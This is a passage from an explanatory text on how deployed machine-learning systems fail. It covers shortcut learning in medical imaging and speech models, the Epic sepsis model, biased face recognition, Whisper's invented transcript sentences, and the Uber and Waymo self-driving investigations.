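Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and tested them. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they had to rebuild the models because researchers usually published instructions for making a model but not the trained model. The same instructions could produce different models, so the team made hundreds of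 versions.

The first set of models, like the published ones, was trained on X-rays from two separate sources. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific articles and from websites, and the 112,120 without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the typeface of a label, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The models did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A second set, trained on the Spanish X-rays, also did well on X-rays from its own source and badly on the other collection. This was surprising because its positive and negative cases had come from the same region.

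DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Large networks might be unusually prone to shortcuts, but simpler models showed the same drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients might have had COVID-19 without visible signs in the lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

The researchers then used heatmaps to look for the cues the models relied on. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture and the letters that mark left and right. The team also trained image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, which suggests that the data contained real signs of disease, but they often changed the letters and borders too.

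Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. They took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, swapped the letters between them, and measured the change in the model's log-odds. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the positive X-ray placed on the negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million |
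| Letters from the negative X-ray placed on the positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative X-ray | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

A change of 13.85 would raise a predicted probability of 0.1% to 99.9%. Only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative X-ray's score more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's score as much. The letters could therefore make the model highly confident in a wrong answer. These figures are for individual images, and the average effect over many patients might be smaller.

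External validation can miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body on both familiar and unfamiliar data. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, recognising sex could improve a model's predictions at both. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, but this is a rough estimate because they did not measure how much each shortcut contributed.

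Other work on COVID-19 models fits this conclusion. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some models. A model may also do worse on new data from the hospital where it was built. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.76 on one collection of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, which included patients from almost a year later. A shortcut may have caused the drop, but the disease and its treatment also changed over that period.

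DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should contribute X-rays of patients with and without the disease. This would stop a model from using an X-ray's source to predict the diagnosis, although experiments by Zech and colleagues suggest that the proportion of patients with the disease would also have to be similar across institutions.

### Chest drains

Some shortcuts exist at almost every hospital because they come from standard treatment. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied one in a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. The conditions it detected included pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors usually treat this by inserting a drain through the chest wall, so a patient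 whose X-ray shows a drain is already being treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published figure for CheXNet, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

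The evidence that the model used the drains is indirect, because the researchers did not edit them out of the pictures. Part of the gap could have another cause, such as how visible the condition was. They also did not report how confident the model was in the cases it missed, and the model was not in clinical use. Zech and colleagues had warned of the same problem a year earlier, noting that a model that relies on common medical practice may do well at new hospitals and still be of little use. In an emergency department, for example, it might clear patients with a pneumothorax because nobody had yet inserted a drain.

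Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a category such as "pneumothorax" contains subgroups that nobody has labelled. Reviewers can find these subgroups by looking through errors, but only if they notice a pattern. They can also list the subgroups beforehand and label the test cases accordingly. The team used the second method on a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, an uncommon type, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. By these figures, cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases and more than half of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

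A third option is to let a program sort the cases. The researchers grouped the pneumothorax X-rays by the numbers the network computed just before its final answer, then compared the groups with the most and fewest errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the group with the most errors and 84% in the group with the fewest, so a person comparing the two might well have spotted the pattern. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same program did not separate the subgroups the team already knew about.

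Newer work explains why such sorting can fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation in its inputs. The numbers that the program sorts may therefore omit small differences in how a machine took the X-ray, even if those differences affect the network's accuracy. Patient records may not help either, because the features they contain do not always match the subgroups on which a model fails, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

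### Ink on the skin

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network already approved in Europe as a medical device. It detected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in magnified photographs of the skin. Surgeons often draw around a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. To see whether the ink affected the diagnosis, the researchers tested the network on pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each in three versions.

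| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles cleared | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, and heatmaps linked them to the markings. This probably happened because ink had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training pictures, since doctors mark the moles that worry them. A clinic that relied on the network might therefore remove harmless moles because someone had marked them.

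The AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the ink raised the scores of harmless moles without pushing most of them above those of the melanomas. But the diagnostic threshold stayed the same, so many more harmless moles crossed it. The small differences in the share of melanomas detected mean little because there were only 23 melanomas.

A later study by the same group, summarised in Physician's Weekly, superimposed scale bars on the pictures. With four of the scale bars, the network diagnosed more harmless moles as melanoma and recognised only 0% to 43.9% as harmless. The share of melanomas that it detected did not change significantly. The researchers advise users to keep scale bars out of pictures meant for the network unless its makers have taken specific measures against the effect.

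### Recordings without speech

Researchers can also remove the part of an input that should contain the answer. If a model still gives the right diagnosis, it must be getting information from somewhere else. Several research groups have trained models to detect illness from speech. Jouaiti and Ma report that Liu and colleagues identified people with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a well-known speech collection.

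Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same effect in five other collections. They used a program to remove the speech from each recording and join the remaining pieces. They then trained one classifier on the complete recordings and another on the leftover pieces, with different speakers for training and testing. One collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers for it had to predict where each recording was made. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, an average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. The classifiers used features from a speech model called wav2vec 2.0.

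| Collection | Prediction | Speakers | Complete recordings | Speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The result for TORGO is the clearest, since removing the speech did not lower the score. The most important features in one analysis were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But the classifier still scored 0.92 without speech after the volume was evened out. TORGO has only 15 speakers, however, so the test group would have contained about three people, and one unusual speaker could change the score considerably.

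The depression result is weaker than it looks because the score of 0.74, with or without speech, is only moderately better than the score of about 0.66 that a classifier would get by always answering "not depressed". About 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ do not have depression. For Parkinson's disease, removing the speech lowered the score clearly in MDVR-KCL and somewhat in Neurovoz. The Neurovoz team recorded everyone with the same equipment and in the same surroundings, which may have left fewer background cues.

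A pause in speech can also contain medical information, since patients may breathe differently from healthy people and the program that removed the speech may have left faint traces of it. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that they identified the cues or that irrelevant cues accounted for all of the classifiers' success. The UCLASS result shows that recordings can reveal where they were made, and a classifier could use this as a shortcut if patients and healthy volunteers were recorded in different places. The recordings came from research collections, and the study did not examine the classifiers' confidence.

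### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic had built and tested the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that the company put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83.

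The best-known outside test is by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) adds that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so these percentages work out as follows for every 1,000:

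| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 169 | 761 | 930 |

A lower alert threshold would have caught more cases at the cost of more false alarms. It would not have changed the AUC.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a press release from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it considered more meaningful to patients and hospitals. The gap between their figures may therefore reflect the different definitions of sepsis as well as the change of hospital.

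*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Its measure of disagreement between the results was 99.7%, close to the maximum, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital.

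In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotic orders to make predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could improve its score by following the doctor's decision, but its warning would then come too late to help. An antibiotic order, like a chest drain, is a sign that someone has already acted.

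Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms. Each hospital can adjust it using its own past data. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version prospectively, collecting its scores as it ran in everyday care. The study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the first version ran silently for comparison.

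| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, with 60% of cases caught | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version matched or exceeded Epic's figures at three of the four health systems and came within a point of them at the fourth. It did better than the first version at every site and threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Its AUC on this test was between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version's performance had dropped on the same test, which supports the idea that it had been following doctors' decisions.

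The high AUCs, which count each patient once, did not make the alerts easy to use. Scores were issued every 15 minutes, and the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next four hours from each score was between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case. Hospitals also needed different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, such as 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff.

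The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

Testing a model in everyday use is also difficult because its alerts could help make its predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis partly depends on those orders. The effect is probably small, because Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

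### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A model can also accurately predict a poorly chosen target. The leading example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program gave each patient a risk score, and the health system treated a high score as a sign of serious illness. But the developer had trained the program to predict the cost of care.

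The researchers examined the scores, costs and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model could therefore correctly predict a low cost for a very sick patient. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

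External validation might not have revealed this failure. A new hospital that compared the scores with its own costs could have found them accurate, because the same difference in spending exists in much of the country. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score, since the program did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with an outcome the program was not trained to predict. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

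## Audits and official investigations of systems in public use

Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health-cost program because they had a hospital's risk scores, bills and medical records. Most outsiders who want to check a commercial system can only send it inputs and look at the answers. They cannot see how it works or what happened when it failed. Government investigators can often get the company's recordings and question its staff.

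### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label the person in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold online access to these programs, so the researchers could submit photographs like any other customer.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined IJB-A and Adience, two collections commonly used to test face analysis. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. They therefore put together a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

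| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Errors, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Errors, darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Errors, lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Errors, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about 21% of the new collection but only 4.4% of IJB-A. If the error rates for each group stayed the same, IBM's program would be about 95% accurate overall on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, and Microsoft's about 98%. A developer who tested on such a collection would have had little reason to look further.

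IBM's program returned a confidence score with each label. Its scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Only about 65% of its labels for these women were right, so it was overconfident about them as a group.

The audit found the same pattern among the South African members alone, so differences in photograph quality between countries cannot fully explain it. The researchers did not alter the photographs to see what changed the answers, so the audit does not establish which features the programs relied on. Skin colour may not have been the direct cause. A program trained on few photographs of darker-skinned women might, for example, have depended too much on hairstyle.

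IBM, Face++ and Microsoft all released new versions of their programs within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall but 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's was 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

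The difference between the two groups of companies suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements. It is less clear how much the new versions improved on other faces, because the follow-up used the same photographs and the companies knew about the first audit.

### Face recognition

Face recognition is a different task because the program has to identify a person. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison between its owner's stored face and the face of the person holding it. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares a picture of a suspect with every photograph in a database.

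One-to-many searches need an extremely low error rate for each pair. If a program wrongly matches f of all pairs of different people, a search of N photographs produces on average

false matches = N × f

A program that wrongly matches one photograph in a million will return, on average, 19 innocent people per search of a database of 19 million photographs. Developers therefore have to set a much stricter threshold for such searches, which makes the program miss more of the people it should find.

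The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. Its study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST (2019) reported that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while differences in false negatives were much smaller. NIST expected the most accurate programs to show smaller differences between groups because they made far fewer errors.

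NIST also pointed out that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, whereas a false positive in a one-to-many search puts an innocent person on a list for further investigation.

The technology has improved considerably since that study. In slides that follow one American developer's programs from 2017 to 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST shows large, lasting gains in accuracy and warns about organisations that still use old programs. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its program had achieved top results in NIST's latest one-to-many test. This result applies only to the version the company submitted, and customers may be running an older one.

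British police were in that position. They search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 25,000 times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2025) to test the software, version 5.5 of a program by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a match anyway. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reported the following rates:

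| Person in the search photograph | False positive identification rate | False matches in 1,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |

The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people. Among Black people, it was much higher for women (9.9%) than for men (0.4%).

These rates apply to a low threshold. Raising it reduces false matches but also gives police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders ordered a higher threshold because of the bias, then reversed the order after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, but the figures do not show how many.

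The test results became public in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a second test covers an Idemia program intended for a new national matching service. The ministry said this program had no statistically significant bias. As with Cognitec's program, the result will depend partly on the threshold police choose.

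### Wrongful arrests

A false face recognition match does the most damage when police treat it as proof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026. In one of them, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

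The victim of the carjacking had also picked Woodruff's picture from a photo lineup. This did not independently confirm the match, because face recognition finds the people in a database who look most like the suspect, and a witness may easily mistake one of them for the person they saw. To confirm a match, police need evidence of another kind, such as a phone's location or a stolen item.

A high similarity score can also mislead because it is not a probability of guilt. Suppose a program finds 90% of the suspects who are in the database and returns a false match for 5.5% of those who are not. If half of the suspects are in the database, about 6% of the program's matches are false (0.055 / (0.90 + 0.055)). If only one in ten is, about 35% are false, even though the score is the same.

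The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Employees acting on false matches confronted customers, banned some from its shops and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted that false matches were more common in areas where most residents were Black or Asian, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

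The nine arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate because nobody has published how many searches police ran. Other cases probably exist, since a wrongly accused person may never learn that police used face recognition.

### Sentences that nobody said

In speech transcription, a confident error can be a whole sentence long. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle and Microsoft offered it through their cloud services and that people had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month.

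For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from a research collection called AphasiaBank. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they mentioned violence or made false claims about people. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper's transcript included a statement that he had killed a number of people.

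To find text that Whisper had invented, the researchers transcribed each recording twice, compared the results, and checked suspicious transcripts by hand. As with DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays, a difference between attempts was a sign of guessing. The method would miss any invention that Whisper repeated word for word, so the true rate may have been higher.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. It did this more often when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. People with aphasia often pause for a long time to find a word, which could explain the difference. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot writes an answer, so it can continue with plausible text when there is nothing to transcribe. The researchers did not test this directly by adding pauses to recordings. They ran the affected recordings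 through other companies' transcription services, which did not produce comparable inventions. Whisper's design or training is therefore a more likely cause than the recordings alone.

Developers usually judge transcription by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words a program replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a program makes 800 ordinary mistakes in 1,000 recordings of 20 words each, its rate is 4%. If it also adds a ten-word sentence to 10 of the recordings, the 100 extra errors raise the rate to 4.5%. Misspelling 100 names would have the same effect. Whisper could therefore have a better word error rate than its competitors and still make mistakes that they did not.

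Koenecke and colleagues did not measure Whisper's confidence in the invented sentences. The model computes probabilities for its words, but an ordinary transcript does not show them, and an invented sentence looks the same as a real one. Readers need the recording to tell the two apart. *Fortune* reported that a Whisper-based medical transcription tool used by more than 30,000 clinicians deleted the original audio.

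OpenAI has updated Whisper since the audit. When the researchers reran the affected recordings in December 2023, most of the invented passages were gone. This probably overstates the improvement, because Whisper's output varies between runs and it would have transcribed some of these recordings correctly on another attempt even without the update. A fairer test would also include recordings that had not produced invented passages before.

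User reports suggest that the problem continued. According to *Fortune*, a researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These accounts are not from a controlled study, but they are compatible with a rate of 1%. An hour of audio contains 360 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 97% of hour-long transcripts would contain some (1 − 0.99³⁶⁰).

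### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running experimental software by Uber, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

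| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane |
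| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For instance, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

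Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed or direction from a single position. After several of the changes, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was, although she was walking steadily across the road.

Even if the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept that label long enough to track her.

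The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the crash already required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the employee could take over. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe. It sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

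The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty rather than a confident error, and the NTSB's timeline gives no confidence scores. The rest of the software did not respond to this uncertainty with caution. It treated each new label as settled and made a definite prediction from it. A system can therefore act with unjustified confidence even when its classifier's output is uncertain, because of the rules programmers wrote for using that output.

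Uber's earlier record gave little warning of this. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car had struck something in only two. Such a record is weak evidence of how the cars would handle an unusual situation that they seldom met or that a human driver had handled. But the danger was foreseeable. Employees told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's training covered such encounters.

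According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The newer software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result supports the NTSB's explanation but does not show how much each change contributed, because Uber had also changed other parts of the software.

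The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to make sure employees watched the road. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar could interfere with the test equipment. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

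### Waymo and stopped school buses

Unlike Uber's experimental car, which had a human supervisor, the cars of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. It considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely.

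In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall, carried out as a software update, because its cars could stop correctly for a school bus and then drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. A long-standing feature kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a stopped car as blocking the school bus and move it to clear the way.

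The car's behaviour was unintended. A change to another part of the software had made a courtesy rule conflict with a safety rule, and the car gave priority to the courtesy rule. It may still have detected the bus and its stop arm. The recall report does not give the software's level of confidence that the car was blocking the bus.

Waymo's overall safety figures would not have exposed the problem. When it announced the recall, the company said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo calculates such figures by comparing its crashes per mile with estimated rates for human drivers in the places where it operates. According to the recall report, the school-bus behaviour caused no collisions, so it did not affect the figure.

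The behaviour was also rare in relation to the distance driven. Waymo knew of 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or roughly one per million miles at two million miles a week. Citations understate the number of incidents, because police do not see every one. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district wrote in a letter that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. One car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

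Waymo had installed the update in all affected cars by 17 November, but some still passed school buses. Five of Austin's 19 cases happened after the company told the district it had updated the software. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure on 12 January 2026, when another car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students. The car stopped and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove on.

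On that occasion the software flagged the case as uncertain and passed it to a person, as developers often recommend, but the person got it wrong. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. This does not excuse Waymo's car, but it shows why a comparison with human drivers should use their measured rate of violations rather than assume they always obey the law.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a review of the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The review is not a finding that the update failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025,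 but the public cannot see the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the update does not mean that the problem got worse. Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished installing the update, and the period after the update was probably much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the following ten, 60% would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. A proper comparison requires the dates of all the incidents and the number of stopped school buses that the cars met. Even if the rate fell, the later incidents would mean that the update had not eliminated the behaviour, or that the cars had another fault with a similar result.

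### What investigators could obtain

Official investigators could often explain a failure because they had evidence from inside the system. Uber gave the NTSB data on the car's entire final trip, a playback of its sensor recordings, video from inside the car, and records of earlier crashes. Uber and Volvo described how their systems worked, and investigators interviewed employees.

Combining these sources let the NTSB check what people told it. The woman in the driver's seat said she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no activity at that time, and records police obtained from a streaming service showed that a video had been playing on her phone.

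The software discarded the woman's path each time her label changed, which a video of the crash could not have revealed. Footage of the Waymo case in Atlanta also left the cause unclear. It showed a car stopping and then driving around a bus, which could have meant that the car failed to detect the stop arm or predicted that the bus was about to leave. Waymo's engineers found the explanation, and the company gave it in a legally required report. NHTSA can also put detailed questions to a manufacturer, as it did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

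Outside auditors lacked official investigators' powers to inspect systems and require answers. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure how often a program mislabelled darker-skinned women but could not inspect its training data. Koenecke and colleagues linked the text Whisper invented to pauses in speech but could not require OpenAI's engineers to answer questions. The Michigan team that tested the Epic Sepsis Model had patient records and the model's scores, which were enough to show that it performed poorly on those patients but not to establish why. However, auditors can run thousands of planned tests and calculate an error rate, while a crash investigation covers a single event in great detail and cannot show how common the fault is.

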